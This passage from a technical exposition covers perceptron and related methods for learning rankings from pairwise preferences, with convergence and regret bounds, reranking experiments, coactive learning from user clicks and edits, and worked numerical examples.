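The fraction τ/(2τ + 4R²) approaches one half as τ grows but never reaches it, so Shen and Joshi's statement that a threshold much larger than R makes the margin at least half the best one is true only in the limit. Most of the benefit comes early. Doubling the permitted updates guarantees a quarter of the best margin, while going from 4,000 to 40,000 adds less than a twentieth.

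The learner can do better than these worst-case bounds. On the three articles, a threshold of 1 led to four updates and a margin of 0.71, the largest possible. With D² in place of 4R², the theorem guarantees only at most 14 updates and a margin of at least 0.10.

Rachkovskij and colleagues derive a limit of the same form, 2(R² + β)/γ², for classifiers with many classes and a threshold β. They also note that more updates don't necessarily mean slower training, since the learner may make more of them in each pass.

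### Why the margin is usually unknown and often small

The theorem is less useful in practice because γ isn't known before training. It depends on the best weight vector, and the training is meant to find a good one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) raise the same difficulty in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* for models that predict the probability of each preference. The score that people's judgments reflect can't be observed, so it is unclear how to measure or widen its gaps.

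A training run does provide some information. The first step of the proof shows that kγ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ when the weights start at zero, so at any point

γ ≤ ‖wₖ‖/k.

Anyone can compute the right side during training. In the worked example, it is √2/2, or 0.71, after the second update. The weights (1, 1) have exactly this margin, so no other weights have a wider one. If the weight vector has length 1,000 after a million updates, the margin is at most 0.001, but the run cannot show whether the margin is tiny or the judgments are not separable.

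Margins become small when many items have to fit into one order. If m items form a chain from best to worst, there are m − 1 gaps between neighbours, each at least γ. Weights of length one give items of length at most R scores between −R and R, so all the gaps together cannot exceed 2R. Therefore

γ ≤ 2R/(m − 1), and 4R²/γ² ≥ (m − 1)².

With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 is possible only for a chain of 21 items or fewer. For a chain of 1,000 items, the theorem's limit is at least 998,001 updates, however good the features are.

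The learner may need far fewer updates. If the only feature is an item's rank, from 1 for the worst to 1,000 for the best, the first update makes the weight positive and every pair is then in the right order. The margin is small only because neighbouring items have short difference vectors. A variant of the perceptron divides each difference vector by its length before adding it. It makes at most 1/ν² updates, where ν is the smallest score gap across all pairs after this division, using the unit-length weights that make that gap as large as possible. In the rank example ν is 1, so the variant needs at most one update. Dividing by length helps when items are close together but differ in a consistent way, but not when satisfying one close pair conflicts with satisfying another, because then the range of acceptable weights is narrow.

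Another option is to leave out the closest pairs. Shen and Joshi point out that it is hard to tell whether a document is more relevant than the one ranked just below it, while the document ranked 5 is more reliably better than the one ranked 15. If the scores are evenly spaced and the learner uses only pairs at least ten places apart, the margin is ten times as wide and the limit on updates is a hundredth as large. The learner then has no direct evidence about the order of close neighbours, but that evidence was often poor.

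Pukdee and colleagues tested how much small gaps matter for learning. They gave 16 items known scores between −1 and 1, then made a second version with the same order but evenly spaced scores, about 2/m apart for m items. A neural network trained on simulated comparisons ranked pairs more accurately with the evenly spaced scores, especially when it had few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest for the closest pairs. The simulated judges were also less consistent about items with similar scores. The experiment therefore combines two effects of small gaps, which make the scores harder to fit and the judgments noisier. The convergence theorem concerns only the difficulty of fitting.

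### Linear programming and ranking support vector machines

A perceptron is not the only way to find weights that satisfy a set of judgments. If some weights satisfy them all, multiplying those weights by a large enough number makes every gap at least 1. The task is therefore to solve the inequalities

w · Δ ≥ 1 for every judgment.

Finding weights that fit all the judgments is a linear program, a standard problem for which good software exists. A solver either returns such weights or, unlike a perceptron, proves that none exist.

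Linear programming also copes better with tiny margins. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method in 1979 and Karmarkar introduced interior point methods in 1984. The work a polynomial-time method does grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input, including the number of digits in its numbers. It is still unknown whether the number of arithmetic steps can depend only on the number of unknowns and inequalities, not on the number of digits.

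The perceptron is an old method for solving linear programs, but its running time is not polynomial. A few more digits in the features can make the margin many times smaller, and the number of updates can grow with the square of that factor. Hoberg and Rothvoss (2016), in *An Improved Deterministic Rescaling for Linear Programming Algorithms*, improve a known remedy, rescaling. When the perceptron makes too little progress, their algorithm finds a direction in which the region of acceptable weights is thin and stretches the space along it, so that the region takes up a larger share of the possible directions. At the end it converts the solution back to the original features. For m inequalities and n unknowns, the running time is roughly mn³ log(1/ρ), where ρ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the part of the region where weights have length at most one. Halving ρ adds only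 a fixed amount of work, while it raises the ordinary perceptron's limit on updates about fourfold.

Extremely small margins may be rare in data that contain some randomness. *Smoothed analysis of algorithms* describes a result by Blum and Dunagan, who added small random noise of size σ to each of n input vectors with d features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the perceptron then needs at most a constant times d³n² log²(n/δ)/(δ²σ²) iterations. This helps explain why the perceptron often works well despite its poor worst case. The result doesn't apply directly to pairwise judgments, because difference vectors that share an item also share its noise. Noise also cannot remove the crowding that occurs when many items have to fit into one order.

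A ranking support vector machine solves the same inequalities but chooses among the solutions. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, introduced it for learning to order search results. It looks for the weights that minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξⱼ, subject to w · Δⱼ ≥ 1 − ξⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0.

The slack ξⱼ is the amount by which judgment j falls short of the required gap, and C sets how heavily shortfalls count. If the judgments are separable and C is large enough, all the slacks are zero and the method returns the shortest weight vector whose gaps are all at least 1. That vector's margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest vector also has the widest margin. For the three articles, the first two judgments require 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2, and the shortest vector that satisfies this is (1, 1). The support vector machine returns these weights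 wherever its search begins, while a perceptron that starts at (5, 3) stays there.

If the judgments are not separable, the slacks allow the weights to violate some of them. Finding the weights that satisfy as many judgments as possible is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Joachims instead minimizes the total shortfall, which makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

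| Method | Weights it finds for separable judgments | Result if no weights fit |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | any that satisfy all judgments | keeps updating |
| Perceptron with threshold τ | margin of at least γτ/(2τ + 4R²) | keeps updating |
| Linear programming | any that satisfy all judgments | establishes that none exist |
| Ranking support vector machine | widest margin, if C is large enough | a compromise that depends on C |

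For a fixed, moderately sized set of judgments, the support vector machine is usually the better choice, because it gives a definite answer with the widest margin. Linear programming is the most direct way to check whether the judgments are separable. The perceptron needs only one judgment at a time, can continue from its current weights when new judgments arrive, and takes only a few lines of code.

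## Training on ranked lists of candidates

Ranking k items gives k(k − 1)/2 pairwise judgments, because each item is preferred to every item below it. A ranking of five items gives 10 judgments, and a ranking of 1,000 gives 499,500.

Reranking uses long lists of candidates. A baseline program, such as a translation system, first produces many candidate outputs for each input, and a learned score then picks one. The score can use features of the whole sentence, which are awkward for a program that builds the sentence piece by piece. Shen and Joshi describe a Chinese–English task with about 1,000 source sentences, 1,000 candidate translations of each, and 20 features per candidate. At four bytes per number, the candidates take up about 80 megabytes. Storing a difference vector for every pair of candidates for the same sentence would take about 40 gigabytes, but the computer had 2 gigabytes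 of memory.

A program ranked these translations by BLEU, a metric that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with reference translations written by people. For Shen and Joshi's other task, choosing between grammatical analyses of a sentence, the order depended on how closely each candidate matched an annotator's analysis. Ranking candidates this way takes almost no effort. It also cannot produce cycles, because each candidate gets a single number, whereas people could hardly sort 1,000 translations so consistently.

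### The best candidate against the rest

The simplest way to save work is to use only the pairs that include the best candidate, which leaves 999 pairs in a list of 1,000. Collins and Duffy, in *New Ranking Algorithms for Parsing and Tagging*, update on at most one of these pairs each time the learner sees a list:

1. Score every candidate for the sentence.
2. Find the candidate with the highest score.
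3. If it is not the correct one, add the correct candidate's feature vector to the weights and subtract the top scorer's.

The usual convergence proof still works because every update adds a difference vector that the current weights misclassify. Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, bounds the number of updates by D²/δ², where D and the margin δ are computed only over pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate. The number of candidates does not appear in the bound, which is useful because a sentence can have exponentially many analyses.

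However, the learner gets no information about the order below the top. In the worked example, the reader ranked the three articles C, A, B. With all weights at zero, the scores are tied, and if the learner treats A as the top scorer, it adds C − A = (−1, 2) to the weights. The scores are then 4 for C, 3 for B and −1 for A. C is on top, so the updates stop with A and B in the wrong order. This is harmless if the program outputs only the top candidate, but the learner could still have learned something about what makes an article good from the judgment "A over B".

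### Using every pair

Shen and Joshi's Algorithm 1 checks every pair in a list, computing difference vectors as needed. If a pair's score gap is at or below the threshold τ, the algorithm updates the weights before checking the next pair. This is the threshold rule applied to one pair after another, so the limit of (2τ + 4R²)/γ² updates still holds.

This solves the memory problem but is slow. Checking each pair requires a dot product, so a list of 1,000 candidates with 20 features takes about 10 million multiplications per pass. The learner can't compute the 1,000 scores once and reuse them for every comparison, because each update to the weights changes the scores.

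Their Algorithm 2 avoids this by leaving the weights alone until it has checked the whole list:

1. Score each candidate once and set a counter for it to zero.
2. For every pair whose gap is at or below τ, add one to the better candidate's counter and subtract one from the worse candidate's.
3. After the last pair, multiply each candidate's feature vector by its counter and add the results to the weights.

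Processing a list now takes 20,000 multiplications and 499,500 comparisons between stored numbers, plus at most 20,000 multiplications for the update. With the three articles and τ = 0, all three pairs are tied at the start. The counters end at 2 for C, 0 for A and −2 for B. The update is therefore 2C − 2B = (2, 2), which puts all three articles in the right order.

The risk is that many corrections based on the same old weights can add up to a step that is much too long. The convergence proof shows how much this can cost. If a list has e wrong pairs, the update raises the overlap with the best weights by at least eγ, just as e separate updates would. The length of the combined correction is at most R times the sum of the counters, ignoring their signs. That sum is at most 2e, because each wrong pair changes two counters by one, and also at most k²/2, which it reaches when a list with an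 even number of candidates is exactly upside down. The squared length of the correction is therefore at most

R² × 2e × k²/2 = ek²R².

The squared length of the weights grows by at most e(2τ + k²R²), and the rest of the proof goes through as before. Over the whole of training, the learner finds at most

(2τ + k²R²)/γ²

wrong pairs, and it cannot make more updates than that. With τ = 0 and lists of 1,000, this limit is 250,000 times the limit for Algorithm 1.

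The delay did little harm in practice. When Shen and Joshi compared the two algorithms on grammatical analyses, Algorithm 1 needed fewer passes, but Algorithm 2 took less time, reached a similar accuracy and was less prone to overtraining.

### Sampling and sorting

Even with stored scores, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Hopkins and May (2011) reduce this number by sampling in *Tuning as Ranking*. For each source sentence, they draw 5,000 random pairs of translations, discard those whose metric scores differ by less than 0.05, and keep the 50 pairs with the largest differences. An ordinary linear classifier then learns from the difference vectors. They favour large differences because they mainly want good translations to score higher than bad ones. On three language pairs, the resulting translations were about as good as those from a more complicated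 method that could also handle thousands of features.

The results of sampling depend on its settings and partly on luck. Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, include every pair without visiting each one. Their method minimizes the sum of squared hinge losses, where the hinge loss is the amount by which a score gap falls short of 1. For a pair that falls short, the squared loss is

(1 − sᵢ + sⱼ)².

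Multiplying out this square leaves a total over all pairs that depends only on how many such pairs each candidate belongs to on either side and the sum of the scores it should have beaten by more. A sorted tree of the scores provides these numbers in time proportional to k log k. For 2,748 sentences with an average of 3,600 translations, or about 18 billion pairs, the calculation took 8 minutes, while the sampling method took 13. On six language pairs, the final BLEU scores were 0 to 0.6 points higher than with sampling. The counters in Algorithm 2 also count pairs that fall short, so a sorted tree should speed up that algorithm too.

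### Uneven margins

If a program outputs only its top candidate, swapping the first and second candidates changes the output, while swapping the 30th and 50th changes nothing. Shen and Joshi therefore give each pair a weight that depends on the two ranks i and j, where i is the better one:

g(i, j) = 1/i − 1/j.

The update becomes

w ← w + gΔ, if w · Δ ≤ gτ,

so g determines both how large a gap the learner requires and how far it moves when the gap is too small.

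| Ranks compared | g |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.900 |
| 1 and 30 | 0.967 |
| 21 and 30 | 0.014 |

For the same difference vector, misordering the candidates ranked 1 and 30 moves the weights 68 times as far as misordering those ranked 21 and 30.

Shen and Joshi chose this function for its simplicity and left open which function would be best in theory. Its values add up along the list: g(1, 2) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3). The required gaps from the top of the list to the bottom therefore total less than τ, however long the list is. With even margins, the required gaps in a list of 1,000 candidates total 999τ.

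The convergence theorem now bounds the sum of g² over all updates, so the algorithm can make many small corrections near the bottom of the lists but far fewer at the top.

### Results in parsing and translation

Shen and Joshi tested the choice of pairs on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, using Algorithm 2 with about 1.07 million candidate analyses and 521,498 features. The F-score combines the percentage of phrases in the chosen analysis that are correct with the percentage of correct phrases that the analysis contains.

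| Pairs used in training | F-score on 2,416 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None (baseline parser) | 88.2% |
| Best against the rest | 89.5% |
| All pairs, even margins | 88.0% |
| All pairs, uneven margins | 89.8% |

Training on all pairs with even margins made the parser slightly worse than it was without reranking. In a list of 27 candidates, only 26 of the 351 pairs involve the best one, so most of the updates probably came from distinctions that don't affect the test score. Uneven margins fixed this, but scored only 0.3 points higher than training on just the pairs that include the best candidate.

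The features seem to have mattered more than the choice of pairs. The best-against-the-rest result comes from Shen and Joshi's simulation of Collins and Duffy's method, which used different features from the original. Collins and Duffy's own kernel, which counts every fragment of a sentence's tree diagram, raised the same baseline from 88.2% to only 88.8%.

In translation, the choice of pairs made a bigger difference. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) reports a baseline BLEU score of 31.6, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 points. The three reranking methods below all used the same 20 features.

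| Pairs used in training | BLEU on 878 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None (baseline translator) | 31.6 |
| Best against the rest | 30.9 |
| Top 300 against bottom 300, uneven margins | 32.6 |
| Pairs far apart in rank, uneven margins | 32.9 |

For the last result, the learner used a pair only if the two candidates were at least 20 ranks apart and one rank number was at most half the other. About half of all pairs met both conditions.

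Training the best candidate against the rest scored below the baseline, though within the baseline's confidence range. Shen and colleagues had expected problems with this method because a sentence can have several good translations. One candidate may be close to the first reference translation and another to the second, and it is hard to say which is better. A learner that treats the top candidate as right and the other 999 as wrong learns to reject many good translations.

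The improvement over the baseline came mostly from the features. The method that scored 32.9 scored 31.4 when it used only the baseline's six features, and an older method that tunes the weights directly for BLEU also reached 32.9 with a larger feature set. The 2-point gap between "best against the rest" and the last row is better evidence about the choice of pairs, because both used the same features.

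Both experiments ranked the training lists by comparing candidates with human references, then measured success with the same kind of comparison. They show that the learner can predict a metric, but people might still prefer other translations.

### Thresholds between rating levels

If each item comes with a rating, a learner can do without pairs altogether. Crammer and Singer, in *Pranking with Ranking*, propose PRank, a perceptron that learns a weight vector together with thresholds that divide the scores into rating levels. Five levels need four thresholds. The predicted level is the first one whose upper threshold is above the item's score, and the top level has no upper threshold. After a wrong prediction, PRank makes these changes:

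1. It finds every threshold that is on the wrong side of the score.
2. If the score was too low, it lowers each of these thresholds by one and adds the item's feature vector to the weights once for each of them.
3. If the score was too high, it raises the thresholds and subtracts the feature vector instead.

Suppose the thresholds are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and an item with a rating of 4 gets a score of 0. Its score should be between 5 and 7, so it is on the wrong side of the first three thresholds. PRank lowers those thresholds to 0, 2 and 4 and adds the item's feature vector to the weights three times. If that vector has length one, the item's new score is 3, which puts it in level 3 instead of level 1.

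Crammer and Singer prove that the thresholds always stay in order. They also show that if some weights and thresholds fit all the ratings with margin γ, the prediction errors, measured in levels and added up over all items, total at most

(q − 1)(R² + 1)/γ²,

where q is the number of levels.

Crammer and Singer's main test used people's own opinions, unlike the reranking experiments. The data contained ratings of 1,623 films on a six-level scale. In each run, they picked a viewer at random and had PRank predict that person's ratings one film at a time, using other viewers' ratings as features. Over 500 runs, PRank had a lower average error than both a regression method and a perceptron with separate weights for each level.

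A threshold has to mean the same thing for every item. It did in the film test, because each run predicted one person's ratings. It wouldn't for ranks from separate lists, and giving each list its own thresholds would add about as many unknowns as there are candidates.

### Perceptrons for list measures

Search engines show many results at once, so the order below the top result also matters, though progressively less further down the list. A common measure of this is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each document with relevance grade r contributes (2ʳ − 1) / log₂(position + 1), and NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest possible sum. For three documents with grades 2, 1 and 0, the ideal order scores 1, swapping the top two gives 0.80, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.96.

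Chaudhuri and Tewari (2015), in *Perceptron-like Algorithms for Online Learning to Rank*, build this measure into the update. Their learner ranks the documents for one query, sees the grades and changes nothing if the ranking was perfect. Otherwise, it takes each document i in turn and finds the highest-scoring document j with a lower grade. If i does not beat j by at least 1, the update includes

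ηvᵢ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where η is the learning rate and vᵢ is the document's share of the ideal NDCG total. In the three-document example the shares are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. They have a similar purpose to uneven margins, because they make errors about the most relevant documents count most.

If some unit-length weight vector ranks every list correctly with margin γ, the sum of 1 − NDCG over all queries is at most

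4mR²v_max/γ²,

where m is the number of documents per query and v_max is the largest ratio between two nonzero shares in the same list. The total loss therefore stays below a constant however many queries arrive. If NDCG counts only the first few positions, that smaller number replaces m.

The learning rate affects the rankings, unlike in the basic perceptron that starts from zero, because the required gap is fixed at 1. A gap of 0.6 causes a correction, but doubling all the weights would raise the gap to 1.2 and prevent the correction. In the separable case, setting η to 1/(4mR²v_max) is enough to obtain the bound and doesn't require knowing γ. For real search data, which were not separable, Chaudhuri and Tewari tried several rates and used the best.

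On Microsoft's search data, the learner reached an average NDCG of 0.25 over the top ten results, compared with 0.22 for an online version of ListNet, an established ranking method. The two scored nearly the same on data from Yahoo and Yandex.

Chaudhuri and Tewari also give an algorithm that corrects only the worst pair in each list. It does not depend on the learning rate, and its loss bound of 4R²/γ² is within a constant factor of the best any deterministic learner can achieve. But it did poorly on the Yahoo and Yandex data. Chaudhuri and Tewari suggest this is because it treats a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top.

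## Learning from users' choices during use

The methods so far use judgments collected in advance. A search engine or a writing assistant can also gather judgments while people use it. If an engine lists four pages in the order A, B, C, D and someone clicks B and D, they probably would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. If a film service recommends one film and the viewer browses and rents another, the second film was probably the better recommendation. Neither person set out to judge anything, and the viewer may have missed an even better film.

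Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, model this kind of interaction as a series of rounds:

1. The user brings a context, such as a search query.
2. The learner shows the item that scores highest with its current weights.
3. The user returns an item that is somewhat better, though not necessarily the best.
4. The learner adds the difference between the two feature vectors to its weights.

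If y is the feature vector of the item shown and ȳ that of the item returned, the update is

w ← w + ȳ − y.

A user who accepts the item returns it unchanged, so the difference is zero and the weights stay the same. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this learner the preference perceptron.

The three articles from the worked example show how little the user has to do. Suppose the user values sources and illustrations equally, so the true utilities are 4 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. The learner starts with all three articles tied and happens to show B.

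| Round | Weights before | Shown | Returned | Weights after | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | B | A | (2, −1) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | A | C | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 and later | (1, 1) | C | C | (1, 1) | 0 |

The reader didn't name the best article in the first round, but the learner still found it by the third.

An item can also be a whole ranking. In their search experiments, Shivaswamy and Joachims represent a ranking as the sum of the feature vectors of its top five pages, each divided by log(position + 1). Sorting the pages by score then gives the highest-scoring ranking. With base-2 logarithms, a user who swaps the top two pages changes the weights by 0.37 times the difference between their feature vectors, compared with 0.04 times for swapping the fourth and fifth.

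### The learner's weights choose the comparisons

With a fixed set of pairs, the weights determine only which pairs cause an update. In coactive learning, the weights also determine what the user sees, which becomes one side of every comparison.

The item shown had the highest score, so a different item that the user returns cannot score higher, and w · (ȳ − y) is zero or negative. Every correction is therefore a mistake as defined earlier. The learner can update after every judgment without checking for a mistake, and the result is the same as updating only after mistakes.

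It also focuses training on items near the top of the learner's own ranking. The learner gets few judgments about items it would never show, but it rarely needs them.

A learner that updates during use can't stop after a pass without mistakes, as it could with a fixed set, because the next query may be new. The judgments also aren't independent samples from one source, since earlier errors affect which items the learner shows later. The guarantee for unseen pairs that follows from the mistake bound therefore doesn't apply.

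### How much better the returned item has to be

A user who returned only minute improvements would teach the learner very little. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure each improvement against the largest one possible. Let U be the user's utility and y* the best item available. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α (U(y*) − U(y)),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the learner shows a ranking worth 6 and the best is worth 10, then α = 0.25 requires the user to return a ranking worth at least 7. In the example with the articles, the reader's first answer gained 1 out of a possible 2 and the second gained 1 out of 1, so the feedback was strictly 0.5-informative.

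Real users sometimes fall short of this or return something worse. A slack term ξ accounts for the difference:

U(ȳ) − U(y) = α (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ.

If the user in the ranking example returns a ranking worth 5, the left side is −1 and ξ is 2. If the user returns one worth 8, ξ is −1, so unusually good feedback can make up for bad feedback in other rounds. The slack terms let the equation describe any feedback. The learner doesn't need to know α or ξ, which appear only in the analysis.

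### The bound on regret

The regret of a round is U(y*) − U(y), the utility the user lost because the learner didn't show the best item. Suppose the utility is linear, U(y) = w* · y, and no feature vector is longer than R. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

(1/αT) Σξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

The proof reuses the argument for the mistake bound. The current weights never favour a correction, so the same limit on their length holds:

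‖w_{T+1}‖² ≤ 4R²T.

The overlap with the true weights w* grows in each round by exactly the utility that the user's correction gained:

w* · w_{T+1} = Σ (U(ȳₜ) − U(yₜ)).

As before, the lengths of the two vectors limit their overlap, so all the gains together are at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Replacing each gain using the definition of ξ gives

α Σ (U(yₜ*) − U(yₜ)) − Σξₜ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T,

and moving the slack terms to the right and dividing by αT gives the bound.

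With R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and strictly 0.5-informative feedback, the average regret is at most 4/√T, which is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. The worst possible regret is 2. Slack terms that average 0.1 would add 0.2 to the bound however long the learner runs. The bound holds even if every query is new. It also covers a user who improves the item only on average, but the slack terms are then averages over the user's random behaviour and the bound applies to the expected regret.

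As with the mistake bound, the learner can do much better than the regret bound guarantees. In the article example, the total regret was 3, an average of 0.03 over 100 rounds, while the bound allows an average of about 2.04.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no learner can improve on the rate 1/√T in general. Their example has T rounds and T features, with a new feature in each round. The learner has to choose +1 or −1 for that feature, and whichever it chooses, the true weight has the opposite sign and size 1/√T. The learner therefore loses 2/√T in every round, even though the user always returns the best option. In this example R, ‖w*‖ and α are all 1, so the perceptron's upper bound is also 2/√T.

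The example needs a new feature in every round. With a fixed number of features n, what the learner finds out in earlier rounds applies to later ones, and faster learning is possible. For users who always choose the best option, the method in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the total regret over T rounds to the order of n ln T, whereas the perceptron's bound on the total grows with √T. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds give 1,000 for √T and 138 for n ln T with ten features. With 1,000 features, n ln T is about 13,800, so the perceptron's bound is better. The faster method also needs more computation per round, because it keeps track of how features vary together. If users don't always choose the best option, Sakaue and colleagues measure regret against what the users chose, which is a more lenient standard.

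### Why regret replaces the count of mistakes

The mistake bound requires a margin above zero, which a stream of new queries may not have. Some users will return items only slightly better than the ones they were shown, and the lower-bound example shows that a learner can be wrong in every round. A count of mistakes treats a search result that is almost as good as the best one the same as a useless one. Regret weights each mistake by how much utility the user lost, so the total can grow slowly even if the corrections never stop.

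If users don't bother with tiny improvements, a count becomes possible again. Goetschalckx and colleagues assume that the expert corrects a solution in steps, each worth at least κ in utility, and stops when no such step remains. They bound the number of steps, which measures the expert's effort directly. For a perceptron that multiplies each update by the number of steps Cₜ in that round, they prove

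Σ Cₜ² ≤ 4R²‖w*‖² / κ².

With R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 corrections, however many problems arrive.

For the ordinary perceptron, they prove only that the average number of steps falls like 1/√T, which would allow the total to keep growing. Their argument can be tightened to bound the total, because the weight vector gets longer only in rounds with a correction, and there can't be more such rounds than steps. If S is the total number of steps, this gives κS ≤ 2R‖w*‖√S, and therefore S ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/κ². The scaled version's bound has the same constant, but it is a stronger guarantee because it applies to the squares of the step counts and so limits rounds that need many corrections.

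### Do clicks show what users prefer?

All of this requires that users' behaviour yields better items at least on average. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this for web search using records of 16 undergraduates who each answered the same ten questions with Google. Students often reworded their queries, and averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. For each question, the researchers took the ranking from the student's first query and moved every result the student had clicked, including results of later queries, to the top. Five other students judged how relevant the results were.

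The inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. The rest were ties, nearly all because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. About a third of the students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the top two swapped. Clicks improved the rankings in these groups too.

Six improvements for every deterioration is a good ratio, but the study compared clicks with Google's rankings and with deliberately worse ones. As a learner gets better, its rankings will eventually be hard to improve on, so there is less that clicks can improve and more that they can make worse.

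The learning experiments used simulated users. In Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, the learner ranked pages from a Yahoo search dataset whose pages people had graded from 0 to 4. The simulated user looked at the top 25 pages and moved the five with the highest grades to the top. No linear score fits those grades exactly, so the feedback contained errors. The paper compared the perceptron with a ranking support vector machine that trained on the same kind of feedback and was retrained from scratch whenever its set of pairs had grown by 10%. The perceptron had clearly lower regret and took about 30 minutes, while the support vector machine took about 20 hours.

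Retraining explains only part of the huge difference in time, because the support vector machine also had to choose its setting C by cross-validation. In a later film recommendation experiment, the perceptron took about 125 seconds per user and the support vector machine about 260. The difference in regret also depended on the feedback. When the simulated users followed a linear utility without errors, the two methods did about equally well on web search, but the perceptron did much better on films.

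Weakening the feedback from α = 1 to α = 0.1 multiplies the regret bound by ten, but the actual regret rose by far less because the simulated users often gave better feedback than α required. A search engine with heavy traffic might have to batch its updates, making one every k rounds. This multiplies the bound's second term by √k, but the actual slowdown was again smaller.

Learning took far fewer rounds when the user's choices set the direction of each update. A dueling bandit generates both alternatives itself and receives only the user's preference between them. The version in these experiments moved its weights slightly in a random direction and kept the change if the user preferred the results. On web search, it needed about 28,000 rounds to do as well as the perceptron did in fewer than 100, even with the best of 25 combinations of settings.

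### Unstable learning from noisy clicks

*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims and colleagues, 2013) showed that coactive learners can become unstable and ineffective when clicks are very noisy or biased. For example, when the learner already shows the best ranking, a user who agrees with it causes no update, so only wrong clicks change the weights.

Suppose page a is better than page b. Of the users who see a first, 10% click b by mistake, and of those who see b first, 60% click a. Everyone else leaves the order alone. If a leads by one update, the next mistaken click produces a tie. If the learner breaks ties in favour of b, it then shows b first until someone clicks a. In the long run it shows b first in 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or one seventh, of all rounds. The lead of a never exceeds one update, even after thousands of users have agreed that a is better.

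Raman and colleagues address this by showing a slightly perturbed version of the learner's best guess. In the two-page example, the learner could swap the pages at random in a quarter of the rounds. While a leads, each round adds an update in favour of a with probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and one in favour of b with probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. After 1,000 rounds, a leads by about 75 updates, so a single wrong click can no longer put b ahead.

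With the swaps, a quarter of users see b first, compared with one seventh without them. For a single pair, swapping isn't worthwhile. But a search engine uses the same weights for all its queries, so a wrong update on one query can spoil the results of others, and swapping two neighbouring pages usually does a user little harm. Swapping also corrects only for mistakes that depend on position. If b gets more clicks than a in either position because its title is misleading, the learner will still learn to prefer b.

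Perturbation changes one step of the regret proof. The item shown no longer has the highest score, so a correction can agree with the current weights, and w · (ȳ − y) can be positive. If its average is at most β, the squared length of the weights grows by up to 4R² + 2β per round, and the second term of the regret bound becomes

√(4R² + 2β) ‖w*‖ / (α√T).

Larger perturbations allow a larger β, which is one reason to keep the perturbations small. Raman and colleagues prove regret bounds for their learner and report that it substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmarks and with users of a live search engine. The live test matters more because simulated users make only the mistakes the experimenter programs.

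### Choosing which options to show

Some items are hard for users to improve. Someone configuring a computer may dislike the suggested model but not know which processors fit which board. It is easier to choose from several complete configurations. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, propose the Choice Perceptron for this situation. It shows k options, the user picks one, and the weights move by

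η × (chosen option − average of the other options).

With two options, this is the basic pairwise update.

The expected update points in a useful direction even if the user sometimes chooses wrongly, as long as better options are always more likely to be chosen than worse ones. Suppose three options have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the user picks them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chosen option has an expected utility of 2.3, and the other two average 1.85, so the expected gap is 0.45. If the user chose completely at random, the expected gap would be zero.

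The bound on expected average regret is

√(2β/η + 4R²) ‖w*‖ / (α√T) + 2R‖w*‖M/T,

where regret compares the best possible option with the best one shown. M counts the rounds in which the user's choice is expected to provide no information. The constants α and β have similar roles to those above, but now they also depend on how the learner selects the options. It should show options that differ a lot, so that the user's choice reveals something, but that have similar scores under the current weights, so that the choice doesn't merely confirm them.

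Dragone and colleagues always include the option with the highest score. They choose the other options for their distance from it in features and for their own scores, shifting weight from distance to score over the rounds. Only distance counts in the first round, and by the tenth its weight is one tenth.

The Choice Perceptron was tested on simulated users. When recommending computers from thousands of possible configurations, it generally had lower regret than SetMargin, an earlier margin-based method, and needed much less computing time. For planning trips between ten cities, three options worked better than two. Four worked better still for about 40 rounds and then considerably worse, probably because finding four good options was too hard within the 20-second limit, although a 60-second limit didn't help. Human users would also find four long itineraries harder to compare than two.

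### Edits to a language model's drafts

When someone edits a language model's draft, the edited text is presumably better than the draft, even if it is not the best possible. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method called CoRLL on this assumption. CoRLL treats each edit as a judgment that the new text is better than the old, and trains the model with direct preference optimization, a graded update that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

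Two parts of the theory don't carry over fully. First, a language model can't search all possible texts for the one with the highest score, so CoRLL samples a few and shows the best. In a small experiment, three samples were clearly better than one, but nine were little better than three. Second, Tucker and colleagues replace the regret bound 2R‖w*‖√T with the total utility the learner loses by misranking the pairs it encounters. For a linear perceptron this recovers the old bound, but nobody has a comparable bound for a large neural network.

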